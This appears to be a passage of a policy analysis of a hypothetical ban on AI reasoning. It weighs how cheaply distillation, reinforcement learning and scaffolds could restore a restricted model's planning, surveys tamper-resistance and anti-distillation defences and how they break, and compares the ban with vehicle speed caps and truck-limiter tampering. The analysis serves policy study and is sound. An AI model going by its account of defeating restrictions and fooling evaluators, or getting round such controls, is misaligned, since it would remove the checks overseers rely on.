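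Later that month, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the least training that would work. The team started with 59,000 questions and a Google model's reasoning on each, then chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well presented. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The student's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when a simple program made it keep working past the point where it would have stopped. Training on all 59,000 examples took 56 times as much computation and gave about the same result.

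| Training | Examples from a teacher | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, 32 billion parameters | 1,000 | 7 | $14 | 27% before, 50% after |
| s1 with every example | 59,000 | 394 | $790 | 27% before, 53% after |
| DeepSeek's 32-billion student | 800,000 | about 5,400 (estimate) | about $11,000 (estimate) | 73% after |
| R1-Zero, 671 billion parameters, reinforcement learning only | none | 101,000 | $202,000 | 16% before, 78% after |

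The $2 price is DeepSeek's own assumption. The estimates in the third row assume the same training cost per example as in the larger s1 run. All the costs leave out the base model, failed experiments and the teacher's work, though DeepSeek put the cost of creating its 800,000 examples at only $10,000.

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one more right answer adds 3.3 percentage points and small differences mean little. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same 1,000 examples and got 37% on AIME problems rather than 50%. A 7-billion-parameter model got 10%. Small datasets therefore seem to work much better on large models. This is a problem for a ban, because the restricted models most worth restoring would be large.

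Imitation may also reproduce the appearance of reasoning better than the reasoning itself. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that s1's apparent gains from longer thinking came mostly from its poor scores when researchers cut its thinking short. Models trained by reinforcement learning, however, can exceed their earlier best when they work for longer, and someone restoring a model can combine this training with imitation. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists a 32-billion-parameter student that scored 79.7% after further reinforcement learning, nearly matching R1's 79.8%.

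These results are about problems with short, checkable answers, so they don't show that a little training can restore the ability to carry out a project that takes a person 27 hours. DeepSeek's figures suggest this is harder. R1 scored twice as high on AIME as DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but doesn't reason first. On a test of real software repairs, R1 solved 49.2% and V3 solved 42.0%. DeepSeek attributed the small gain to a lack of reinforcement learning on engineering tasks. A thousand worked maths problems would probably undo part of a ban on deliberation, and the rest would take more data and longer training.

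### Whether the ability was there all along

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that 1,000 examples had such a large effect because the model's original training text already contained a great deal of reasoning, and the examples merely activated an existing ability. In support of this, the student improved even though their grader judged only 53.6% of the teacher's answers correct, so it seems to have learned a way of working more than a set of solutions. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) states the conclusion more firmly, describing reasoning as "latent in pretrained weights".

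The most careful test of this idea concerns reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each try, then

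pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test. It solves 2% of the problems with one attempt at each, but 92% with 128 attempts. Now suppose reinforcement learning raises the chance to 90% on four fifths of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The trained model solves 72% on the first attempt, but never more than 80%, however many attempts it gets.

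Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, on maths, programming and visual puzzles. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually passed them when given tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's working on the hardest AIME problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six they could judge. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. Distillation was different, because a teacher could pass on patterns that the students' base models lacked.

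*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference between distillation and reinforcement learning in small models. Distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning improved its first-attempt accuracy more. Using one after the other gave the best accuracy.

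Other papers dispute that the base model sets a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training follows a curriculum. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports on a training method that needs only questions, not their answers. The method doubled one base model's AIME score from 7.1% to 14.2%. When combined with ordinary reinforcement learning, it raised the share of problems another model solved within four attempts from 13.3% to 31.7%. The paper presents this as a sign that the model was solving new problems, but four attempts are too few to show that, because Yue and colleagues' base models often needed a hundred.

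The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because the difference between a rare ability and an absent one matters less as tasks get longer. A model that takes the right step one time in fifty can solve a one-step problem if someone checks fifty answers. If a task needs ten consecutive steps like that and nobody can check them along the way, the model will succeed about once in 10¹⁷ attempts. A developer that makes each step reliable has, for practical purposes, added an ability, even if every step was already latent in the model.

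What a developer gives up under a ban on deliberation depends on whether the ability to reason is already latent in its model or has to come from a teacher. A developer that complies by skipping reinforcement learning hasn't removed anything from the model. If the ability is latent, anyone with the parameters can bring it out, even if every developer complies and no unrestricted teacher exists. The ban is much harder to circumvent if the ability has to come from a teacher and there are no teachers.

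For maths problems of moderate length, the evidence favours the view that reasoning ability is already latent in the base model, and that training on a teacher's output improves it somewhat. But most of this evidence comes from base models whose original training data probably included some reasoning-model output, which a restricted developer would try to exclude. The best exception is a DeepSeek experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before o1. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. So a model can learn to reason without training on a reasoning model's output, though this one didn't learn to do it very well.

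### Making the restriction harder to undo

A developer could try to keep the ability from forming by filtering the model's training data. This is a reasonable way to keep a model from learning a narrow subject, such as how to culture a particular virus, because few documents cover it. But planning appears throughout human writing, including recipes, court judgments and arguments about where to go on holiday, so a filter that removed it all would leave little to train on. Even narrow filters can miss material. DeepSeek removed about six million maths texts that overlapped with its test questions, but acknowledged that paraphrased versions could have got through.

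**Unlearning** is further training meant to make a model lose an ability it already has. It is hard to tell whether the ability is gone or only suppressed. In work on dangerous knowledge, researchers have often found that a little more training brings back much of what unlearning seemed to have removed. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) illustrates how much a model's behaviour can differ from its abilities. One model averaged 16% on five sets of competition problems with its thinking mode off and 60% with it on. After 60 steps of training with the mode off, it still averaged 61% with the mode on. That training wasn't an attempt at unlearning, but an inspector who tested the model only with thinking off would have badly underestimated its abilities.

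In **tamper-resistant training**, the developer simulates someone fine-tuning the model and adjusts the parameters so that the fine-tuning fails. Such defences have tended to hold against the attacks their designers tried, but to fail when somebody else changed the fine-tuning settings. Using them to restrict planning would be harder still, because customers fine-tune models on worked examples for ordinary reasons. A defence would have to let a model learn an insurer's claims procedure from such examples without also learning to plan ahead.

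Developers can also make unrestricted models worse teachers by withholding their chains of thought. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers a summary instead of the full reasoning. Javaheri and colleagues tested this defence on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. The summaries and answers contained enough information that a student also trained with reinforcement learning improved about as much as it would have from the full hidden traces. The students had at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to frontier models.

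The same researchers tested a method that distorts a teacher's output to make it less useful for training students. It looked effective straight after distillation. After reinforcement learning, however, the students of mildly distorted teachers had caught up, even though the distortion had cut the teachers' own performance by 10% or 30%. Only a version that cut the teacher's performance by 86% did lasting damage to its students, and it left the teacher too weak to sell. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter student trained on 5,000 of Claude Fable 5's answers did better at coding with substitute reasoning than with Fable's own (68% against 65% on one test and 60% against 52% on another). Wang was promoting a data service and ran each comparison once, so the size of the advantage is doubtful, but hiding the reasoning evidently didn't prevent the copying.

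Limits in the architecture are the most durable because fine-tuning doesn't make a shallow model deeper. To undo a limit on hidden reasoning, a customer would have to rebuild the network with loops and probably train it much more. Fine-tuning could still teach the model to do more steps of reasoning in each pass.

An architectural limit on written deliberation would be much harder to overcome by training. R1 wrote an average of about 8,800 tokens of reasoning for each problem in a set of 2024 maths competitions, and over 18,000 for the hardest. A model that could handle only 2,000 tokens at a time couldn't reason at that length, whatever its training. It also couldn't read a long contract or a typical programming request. A model that outputs only a decision and a confidence score, as Jev does, also limits written deliberation but is easier to sell.

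### A program that plans for the model

Someone who wants a planner may be able to build one without changing the model, by using a scaffold, which is an ordinary program that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its replies. The program can prompt the model for several possible next steps, prompt it again to predict what each would lead to, score the results and pursue the best. The model only responds to short prompts, and the planning happens in the loop around it. If Richens and colleagues' theorem applies, a restricted model that is good at varied, long tasks already contains the predictions such a loop needs.

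The amount of computation depends on how widely the program searches. If it considers five options at each step and looks three steps ahead, it has to examine 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 possibilities before it acts. If it keeps only the best three at each level, it examines 5 + 15 + 15 = 35. That is a lot of computation for one step, but reasoning also takes a lot. R1 solved 62% of those competition problems and GPT-4o solved 25%, but R1 generated about 12 times as many tokens.

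Crude scaffolds recover very little. When DeepSeek took a majority vote over 64 of GPT-4o's answers, GPT-4o's AIME 2024 score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because each attempt started from nothing and couldn't build on the others. Muennighoff and colleagues got better results from a search program guided by a separate scoring model than from voting, but they tested it on s1, which could already reason. It is still uncertain how much a good scaffold would recover for a model that can't reason. It would probably recover the most in programming and games, where the scaffold can test each option, and the least in work where only the restricted model itself can evaluate a plan.

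Scaffolding doesn't necessarily break a ban on deliberation, since people write the search program and its objective. But the ban wouldn't restrain a user with a bad objective. Records of a scaffold at work are also examples of planning, so a model trained on them could learn to do the search internally.

### Rivals as teachers

Developers already accuse one another of distillation on a scale far beyond these experiments. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had conducted nearly 29 million more exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*).

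The numbers rose again in September, when Anthropic attributed to Alibaba 151 million exchanges aimed at the chain-of-thought reasoning of two Claude models, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That count is nearly 190 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's dataset, though many of the exchanges may have been useless for training. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* describes a government advisory of September 8 that made similar accusations. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that at the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

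These accusations come from competitors and from a government that wants to slow China's AI industry. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese company's research institute, who calls the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate when a company applies it to its own models. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't show how much the Chinese models benefited from distillation. But if the accusations are true, the companies are unlikely to have gone to this trouble for something that didn't work.

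Blocking accounts won't fully stop distillation. Martindale (2026) considers direct campaigns fairly easy to stop, but not the purchase of conversations from third parties (*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). Developers also can't do much to prevent distillation from open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can run privately and which show their reasoning in full.

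### The cost of restricting and the cost of restoring

The two costs fall on different people. A developer that obeys a ban bears the capability penalty in every sale for as long as the ban lasts. Someone who restores a model pays once and can share the result with everyone. A user gains by restoring the model if

V > C / n + p × F

where V is what the missing ability is worth to the user, C is the cost of restoration, n is the number of users who share it, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty.

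Suppose the ability to plan is worth $50,000 to a company and restoring it costs $300,000, roughly what DeepSeek spent turning its base model into R1. No single company would pay for it. If a hundred companies share the cost, each pays $3,000, and a 5% chance of being caught would deter them only if the fine exceeded $940,000. If somebody posts the restored model online for free, restoration costs everyone else nothing.

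An unrestricted model anywhere in the world lowers C because it can supply the training examples. GPT-6 Astra's output costs $50 per million tokens. At that price, a thousand examples of the average length in DeepSeek's dataset would cost about $270, and 800,000 would cost about $215,000. With an open-weight teacher, the only cost would be computing. Without a teacher, someone would have to rely on reinforcement learning, which takes more skill and gave a much worse result than distillation on DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model.

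The possibility of restoring planning puts a restricted developer at a disadvantage beyond its model's reduced capability. If the developer releases its parameters, a rival can restore the planning and sell the improved model without having paid for the original training. The developer would therefore have good reason to keep its model closed, but would then lose the customers who choose open models because they can run and adapt them.

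Even a rule that covered every developer from tomorrow would leave today's open reasoning models in circulation. Whether those models could restore planning in a much stronger restricted model years from now depends on how much latent ability the restricted model has, which is disputed. Wang's student model did much worse with a weaker teacher, which suggests that old teachers would become less useful. The s1 student, however, learned from reasoning that led to a wrong answer nearly half the time, which suggests that a mediocre teacher may be enough.

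## Speed and power caps on cars, motorcycles and trucks

Vehicle makers have capped speed or power many times, sometimes by agreement and sometimes because the law required it. These caps are the closest industrial precedent for companies deliberately selling less performance than they could. Many fast German cars, for example, stop accelerating at 250 km/h because of a setting in the engine's computer. A tuning shop will remove the limit for a few hundred dollars, and owners have been removing it for decades. Retraining a restricted model to plan would be much like this. Several of the caps have lasted for decades, but the voluntary ones that lasted mostly removed performance that customers could hardly ever use.

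### Germany's 250 km/h agreement

Much of the German autobahn has no speed limit, and German carmakers want to keep it that way. *German elections could put a speed limit on the sacred Autobahn* (Hetzner, 2021) quotes the head of Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, as saying that buyers around the world treat the autobahn as a "stamp of approval" for German cars. BMW, Mercedes and Audi, but not Porsche, informally agreed to limit their cars to 250 km/h (155 mph), which helped to protect this advantage by weakening the case for a legal speed limit.

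Accounts differ on the date of the agreement. Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* and The Truth About Cars' *German Speed Limits* place it in the 1970s, as a response to the Green Party. Thapar's *The curious case of the 250kph speed limiter* also places it in the late 1970s, but attributes it to worries about emissions and road deaths. Just Auto and European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters*, which both draw on the same trade newspaper, say BMW started it in 1987 by capping the new twelve-cylinder 7 Series to head off politicians who wanted an autobahn limit. The later date seems more likely, since the Green Party only formed in 1980 and very few cars of the 1970s could reach 250 km/h.

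In 1987 the cap affected almost nobody. By about 2005 a six-cylinder Porsche Boxster could reach 256 km/h and overtake more powerful and more expensive cars that were capped at 250. The Boxster was 2.4% faster, on the only roads in Europe where anyone could legally drive at that speed. One German executive still called the situation "ridiculous" and said that his industry had to respond to its customers. Few people bought such fast cars, but the profit on each was high.

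None of the companies wanted to be seen breaking the agreement first. Mercedes raised the limit to 280 or 300 km/h on some performance models if the customer asked. Audi sold a few cars with a 280 km/h limit as a test, without discussing it publicly. Lexus, a Japanese brand that also followed the cap, planned to drop it but was waiting for Audi. The German companies have since started selling the higher limit as an option, though ordinary models still stop at 250 km/h. Thapar mentions an Audi option package that raised the top speed to 305 km/h and cost 2.6 million rupees, roughly $35,000.

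An industry analyst quoted in Just Auto said the limit had existed "only on paper for years" because so many owners removed it by replacing their engine chips. Thapar doubts that most owners would bother, and credits the limit with contributing to the fall in German road deaths from 13,041 in 1980 to 3,275 in 2018. Any contribution was very small, because hardly any traffic moves at 250 km/h.

### Japan's two caps

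Japanese carmakers agreed to cap first speed and later power. In the mid-1970s the police and government were worried about *bosozoku*, street gangs who raced motorcycles and cars. According to The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008), the Japan Automobile Manufacturers' Association (JAMA) suggested that its members fit a device that cuts off fuel at 180 km/h. Thapar reports that this limiter is still in place. Japan's highest legal speed limit is 120 km/h, so a driver would have to exceed it by 60 km/h before the limiter took effect.

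The power cap followed in 1989, when road deaths had passed 10,000 a year and JAMA asked carmakers not to exceed about 280 horsepower. Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman’s Agreement Explained* notes that the cap applied only to the stated power of cars for the domestic market. The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History* describes how the companies kept building better engines and labelling them all as 280 horsepower. Nissan's Skyline GT-R produced about 320, 14% more than the cap.

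Safer cars and foreign competition undermined the agreement. Road deaths fell during the 1990s as cars gained airbags and anti-lock brakes, so the cap looked less necessary. Foreign manufacturers, who had never agreed to it, were selling increasingly powerful cars. In July 2004 a former chairman of JAMA, Itaru Koeda, announced that the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths, and called for an end to the cap. That claim is hard to reconcile with a review of 97 studies, cited in Ontario's evaluation of truck limiters, which found that speed was the main determinant of how often crashes happen. But the industry no longer wanted the cap, and that October Honda (2004) launched a 300-horsepower Legend.

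The power cap lasted about 15 years and the speed cap has lasted about 50. The most likely reason is that drivers feel extra power whenever they accelerate, even at legal speeds, while almost nobody in Japan misses being able to drive at 200 km/h.

### Motorcycles at 300 km/h

In the late 1990s, motorcycle makers were competing to sell the world's fastest bike. Honda's CBR1100XX reached 285 km/h, narrowly beating an older Kawasaki, and in 1999 Suzuki's Hayabusa reached 312 km/h. The National Motor Museum's *Suzuki GSX1300R Hayabusa* mentions rumours of new laws and import bans, which led European and Japanese manufacturers to agree on a limit of 300 km/h from 2000.

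The agreement hurt Kawasaki most. It was about to launch the ZX-12R, which was rumoured to reach 317 km/h and take the record from Suzuki. According to Jalopnik's *The History Of The Gentlemen's Agreement That Capped Motorcycle Speed*, Kawasaki cancelled the bike's press launch while it made new engine computers to keep it under the limit. In tests by the magazine *Cycle World*, the restricted ZX-12R reached 301 km/h, while that year's Suzuki Hayabusa still reached 307 km/h. A cap introduced while companies are competing for the lead tends to preserve their current order, so it most hurts whichever company was about to move ahead.

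The agreement loosened as the threat of regulation faded. In 2007 the Italian company MV Agusta, which was not an original party, named a motorcycle after its claimed top speed of 312 km/h, although the motorcycle was slower in tests. The speedometers on some motorcycles now stop at 299 and show dashes while the bike keeps accelerating. Crowe pointed out in *Speed limiters on the way out?* that riders could also buy a device that removed the limit.

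### Volvo's cap of 180 km/h

Of these manufacturers, only Volvo accepted a cap on its own and without an obvious threat of legislation. It announced that it would limit every model to 180 km/h from 2020, because its research had identified speeding as one of the remaining obstacles to its aim that nobody should die in a new Volvo. Volvo Cars' *Every Volvo model now comes with a 180kph speed limit* (2020) confirmed on May 20 that the cap had taken effect. Hetzner recalls that German car managers were bemused.

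Volvo's cap appears to have survived. Volvo Cars' *Performance*, a support page for a plug-in hybrid, lists a top speed of 180 km/h. The company said it was prepared to lose potential customers but didn't give a figure. The effect on sales would be hard to isolate because the cap began during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

Several facts suggest the effect was small. Volvo's customers already tend to care about safety, and outside Germany few of them could legally drive above 180 km/h. Some competitors have also chosen low top speeds for engineering reasons. Volkswagen limited its electric ID.4 to 160 km/h, and a sportier version to 180, to save battery range. Volvo may even have gained from the cap, because it brought a lot of publicity to the company's reputation for safety.

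### Truck limiters in Europe

Laws that cap truck speeds take away a capability that operators use every day. A truck needs a powerful engine to climb hills, and the same engine can push it along a flat road faster than its brakes and tyres are built for. A 1992 EU law therefore required speed limiters on trucks over 12 tonnes, set to 90 km/h, and on large buses, set to 100 km/h. In 2002 the EU extended the requirement to trucks over 3.5 tonnes and smaller buses.

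The official evaluation, Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013), found no clear effect in historical data on speeds and accidents, mainly because the data were poor. The researchers then estimated how fast trucks would travel without limiters and applied known relationships between speed and accidents. They calculated that limiters had prevented 9% of fatal motorway accidents involving heavy vehicles, saved about 50 lives a year, and cut heavy vehicles' emissions by about 1%. The researchers call the safety results indicative, but after two decades these calculations were the best evidence for the law.

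They found no clear evidence of market problems or fraud within the EU. In some countries, operators had shifted to lighter vans that didn't need a limiter, though other regulations may have caused this. They thought the main argument for continued EU involvement was equal conditions for commercial vehicles in different countries.

Electric vans have since complicated the 3.5-tonne boundary between vans and trucks. Because of its battery, an electric van can weigh more than 3.5 tonnes while carrying the same load as a diesel van, so it needs a limiter and the diesel van doesn't. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would exempt electric vans of up to 4.25 tonnes, on the grounds that the limiter makes them less attractive to customers. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) objected to the weaker safety standards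 for these vans. The law had faced little resistance for 33 years over heavy trucks, which have no unrestricted rivals in Europe. The pressure for an exemption came from the one part of the market where restricted and unrestricted vehicles compete for the same buyers.

### Tampering in Ontario

Ontario and Quebec have required large trucks to limit their speed to 105 km/h since January 1, 2009. The trucking industry had asked for this. Transport Canada's *Assessment of a Heavy Truck Speed Limiter Requirement in Canada* records that the Canadian Trucking Alliance called in 2005 for a limit on every heavy truck travelling into or within Canada.

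Plonka, Byrne and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks*, compared the three years before the law with three years after it. They counted the drivers who were at fault in collisions on 100 km/h roads, and how many of them were at fault because of speeding.

| Drivers at fault | 2006–2008 | 2010–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Large trucks: speeding, out of all at fault | 46 of 4,320 (1.1%) | 11 of 3,817 (0.3%) |
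| Other vehicles: speeding, out of all at fault | 1,544 of 41,928 (3.7%) | 1,117 of 43,694 (2.6%) |

If the truck drivers' share had fallen only as fast as everyone else's, there would have been about 28 speeding truck drivers in the second period instead of 11. The law may therefore have prevented about six such collisions a year. The difference is statistically significant, but car drivers make a poor comparison group for truckers, and the numbers are small. Plonka and colleagues also checked two common objections. Truckers did not make up for lost time by speeding on slower roads, and among trucks in collisions, the share hit from behind barely changed (10.0% before, 10.5% after).

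Many drivers got around the limit. In a one-year trial, enforcement officers stopped 496 Ontario and Quebec trucks for speeding and plugged a reader into each truck's engine computer. For 48% of the trucks, the reader showed a legal setting of 105 km/h, although the officers had just measured the truck going faster. Another 28% gave no reading, which may also have been due to tampering. Drivers can enter a false tyre size or gear ratio so that the computer miscalculates the truck's speed. They can also misuse a feature that lets owners reward good drivers with a higher limit, or reprogram the computer with a plug-in device.

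More than half of the drivers whose limiters falsely showed a legal setting were going between 110 and 114 km/h. At 115 km/h, an officer may assume the truck has no working limiter and charge the driver without reading the truck's computer. The usual fine was 390 Canadian dollars.

Even so, most truckers seem to comply. In a separate survey of 1,139 trucks, about 80% were travelling at 105 km/h or less, compared with 8% of 47 large buses, which aren't required to have limiters. Neither sample was representative, and many large fleets had limited their trucks before the law required it, so the difference isn't all due to the law.

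The law also survived a seven-year court challenge. Gene Michaud, a trucker charged in 2009 because his truck's limiter was set to 109.4 km/h, argued that the cap endangered him because he couldn't speed up to avoid an accident. An American association of independent truckers backed his challenge. A justice of the peace acquitted him in 2012, but higher courts reversed the decision, and Canada's Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2016.

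### The American proposal

The same association helped defeat a limiter rule in the United States. The idea again came from large companies. The American Trucking Associations, an industry body, petitioned for a rule in 2006, as did the carrier Schneider National and nine others. In 2016 two federal agencies proposed a rule and asked for comments on limits of 60, 65 and 68 mph.

FMCSA and NHTSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Speed Limiting Devices; Withdrawal* (2025) gives the agencies' original estimates for the proposed speed limiter rule. They estimated that the rule would cost $209 million to $1.56 billion a year, depending on the limit, and that a 65 mph limit would save 63 to 214 lives a year and $848 million in fuel and emissions. When FMCSA revived the idea in 2022, about 300 comments supported it in some way and more than 15,000 opposed it.

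Both agencies dropped the proposal on July 24, 2025. They no longer trusted their estimates, because automatic emergency braking might prevent many of the same crashes and because they could not tell how many new crashes would result from trucks moving more slowly than cars. They also objected that a national cap would override higher state speed limits for trucks. The transportation secretary called the rule "absurd", according to Trucking Dive.

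The dispute divided companies that already limited their trucks from drivers who didn't. Commercial Motor reported in 1997 that managers were the strongest supporters of Europe's limit because lower speeds save fuel and reduce wear. A carrier with voluntary limiters has already accepted longer journeys, so a law changes little for it and slows its competitors down. Independent truckers are usually paid by the mile, so driving slower reduces their income. The agencies themselves estimated that the rule could reduce small operators' profits. An AI developer that had already restricted its models would have a similar reason to ask for a common rule, and its rivals might suspect its motives as a result.

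Voluntary limiters may improve safety too. A 2012 study by Hickman and colleagues, summarized in the Ontario evaluation, found that American trucks without limiters were 1.94 times as likely to be in the kind of crash a limiter might prevent. But companies that choose limiters may be more careful in other ways.

### A power limit and a warning

France limited motorcycles to 100 horsepower in 1984 to reduce accidents, and in 1995 it obtained an exemption from European rules to keep the limit. Owners could restore a motorcycle to its original power, but insurers then refused to pay for accidents. Suguenot, a member of the French parliament, complained about this in 2010 in *Question écrite n° 94906*. The government replied that the refusal was normal because the owner had broken the law. Losing insurance cover is a stronger deterrent than a 390-dollar fine, because a serious accident could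 ruin an uninsured rider.

France's limit on motorcycle power ended because of the EU's single market. Duby-Muller (2014) asked for a timetable in *Question écrite n° 50345*, and the government confirmed that a European regulation would abolish national power limits for new motorcycles from January 1, 2016. According to a later question in the Assemblée nationale, the EU required anti-lock brakes on medium- and high-performance motorcycles at the same time. France had kept its cap for over 30 years, but its neighbours had not adopted it, and the common EU rules required safety equipment without limiting performance.

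The EU's approach to cars is softer. RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July* explains that since July 2024, every new car sold in the EU has needed a system that recognizes the local speed limit and warns drivers who exceed it. Drivers can override the system or switch it off, though not permanently, according to Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently*. The United Kingdom didn't require the system, but the RAC expected carmakers to leave it in cars sold there because removing it would add to production costs.

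ETSC's *MEPs urged to prevent weakening of Intelligent Speed Assistance requirements* (2021) describes speed assistance as the most important part of a package of safety technologies that analysts for the European Commission expected to prevent 25,000 deaths within 15 years. The number of deaths prevented will depend on whether drivers leave the technologies on. In a survey by FIA Region I, a group of motoring clubs, many drivers considered speed assistance less reliable than adaptive cruise control and used it less. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 59% of more than 500 German truckers did not keep their assistance systems on continuously, and that speed assistance was among the systems they switched off most. The EU avoided a fight over performance by letting drivers keep their vehicles' performance, but this probably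 reduced the safety benefit.

### What the caps cost

| Cap | Form | In force | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| German cars, 250 km/h | Agreement | Since 1987 or earlier, with paid exceptions | Speeds legal only on parts of the autobahn |
| Japanese cars, 180 km/h | Agreement | Since the mid-1970s | Speeds that are never legal in Japan |
| Japanese cars, 280 horsepower | Agreement | 1989 to 2004 | Acceleration on any road |
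| Motorcycles, 300 km/h | Agreement | Since about 2000, loosely | Speeds illegal almost everywhere |
| Volvo, 180 km/h | One company's policy | Since 2020 | Speeds illegal in most countries |
| French motorcycles, 100 horsepower | Law | 1984 to 2016 | Acceleration on any road |
| EU trucks, 90 km/h | Law | Since the 1990s | Working time |
| Ontario and Quebec trucks, 105 km/h | Law | Since 2009 | Working time |

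A rough calculation shows that speed caps penalize truckers far more than owners of fast cars. Suppose the owner of a fast German car finds 50 km of empty autobahn in a year on which to drive flat out. That distance takes 12 minutes at 250 km/h and 10.7 minutes at 280 km/h, so the 250 km/h cap adds about a minute a year to the owner's driving time. American truckers may drive for up to 11 hours a day. In that time, a truck held to 65 mph covers at most 715 miles, compared with 770 at 70 mph, so the trucker loses 7% of the distance every day.

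The agreements on top speed have therefore survived, at least for ordinary models, while the one on power, which drivers could feel, was widely broken and then abandoned. The caps that took working time from truckers came from governments, which could bind every competitor on the same roads. The loss was modest, and fuel savings offset part of it. American fleets that limit their own trucks are a partial exception, but they do it partly to save money.

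These cases also suggest that a voluntary cap needs the threat of government action. The German, Japanese and motorcycle agreements all began when manufacturers feared this, and the motorcycle agreement weakened as that fear faded. Volvo faced no such threat, but its cap probably cost it very little.

### Why AI is a harder case

An officer with a speed gun can tell from the roadside whether a truck is obeying a cap, but there is no comparable way to check a ban on deliberation. A cap on opaque serial depth is closer to a speed limit. In the Ontario trial, however, officers discovered the false settings only because they had measured the trucks' speed independently, so a depth limit would also need a check that doesn't rely on the operator's own number.

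The disadvantage from a vehicle cap also doesn't compound. A truck that loses 7% of its daily distance this year will lose 7% next year, and building a slow truck doesn't make its manufacturer worse at designing the next one. A developer under a ban on deliberation might fall further behind each month, partly because AI models now do much of the work of building their successors. The German cap did become more burdensome as ordinary engines grew powerful enough to reach it, but that took nearly two decades. A fixed depth limit that is harmless at first could become burdensome much sooner, because normal scaling keeps making AI models deeper.

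Rivals who ignored a vehicle cap gained little. Porsche stayed outside the German agreement from the start without threatening BMW or Mercedes, because few people choose a car for how it performs above 250 km/h. But a developer that ignored a ban on deliberation could win most of the long, valuable tasks that customers now give to agents.

Leaving a vehicle agreement was also easy, which made joining less risky. BMW's engines could already exceed 250 km/h, so if a competitor had suddenly pulled ahead, BMW could have changed a setting. A developer leaving a ban on deliberation would have to retrain its models, so before joining it would have to consider how far behind it might fall in the meantime.

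## Industries that accept limited software in return for reliability

Some software buyers insist on limits. Spacecraft engineers and aviation regulators reject programs that would probably work, because nobody can show that they always will. They accept restrictions mainly because restricted software is easier to check. A ban on deliberation doesn't yet make an AI system easier to check, so it may not yet help developers sell to customers like these.

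### Code that a tool can check

Two common limits, on recursion and on dynamic memory allocation, concern memory. A recursive function is one that calls itself. To list every file on a disk, for example, it can list the files in one folder and then call itself on each folder inside. Each unfinished call uses memory, so folders nested deeply enough will crash the program. Dynamic memory allocation, in which a program requests more memory as it runs, can also fail at a bad moment.

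MISRA C, a set of guidelines for safety-related software, forbids recursion and dynamic memory allocation, though developers can justify exceptions. *A Rationale-Based Classification* (2021) describes MISRA C as the most authoritative and widespread subset of the C programming language. Recursion makes it hard to work out how much memory a program might need, according to *MISRA C:2023 Rule 17.2*, a page from MathWorks, which sells code-checking tools. MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 D4.12* warns that programs with dynamic memory can behave unpredictably, for instance by reading memory they have already freed.

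*The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006) proposed ten coding rules for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which builds space probes. Most existing guidelines had well over 100 rules and little effect on what programmers did, and software tools could rarely check compliance. Tools could mostly check Holzmann's ten. One rule bans recursion, which lets a tool list every possible chain of function calls. If the longest chain has five functions and each needs at most 200 bytes of memory, the calls never need more than 1,000 bytes. With recursion, the memory needed depends on the input, and 10,000 nested calls could take two million bytes.

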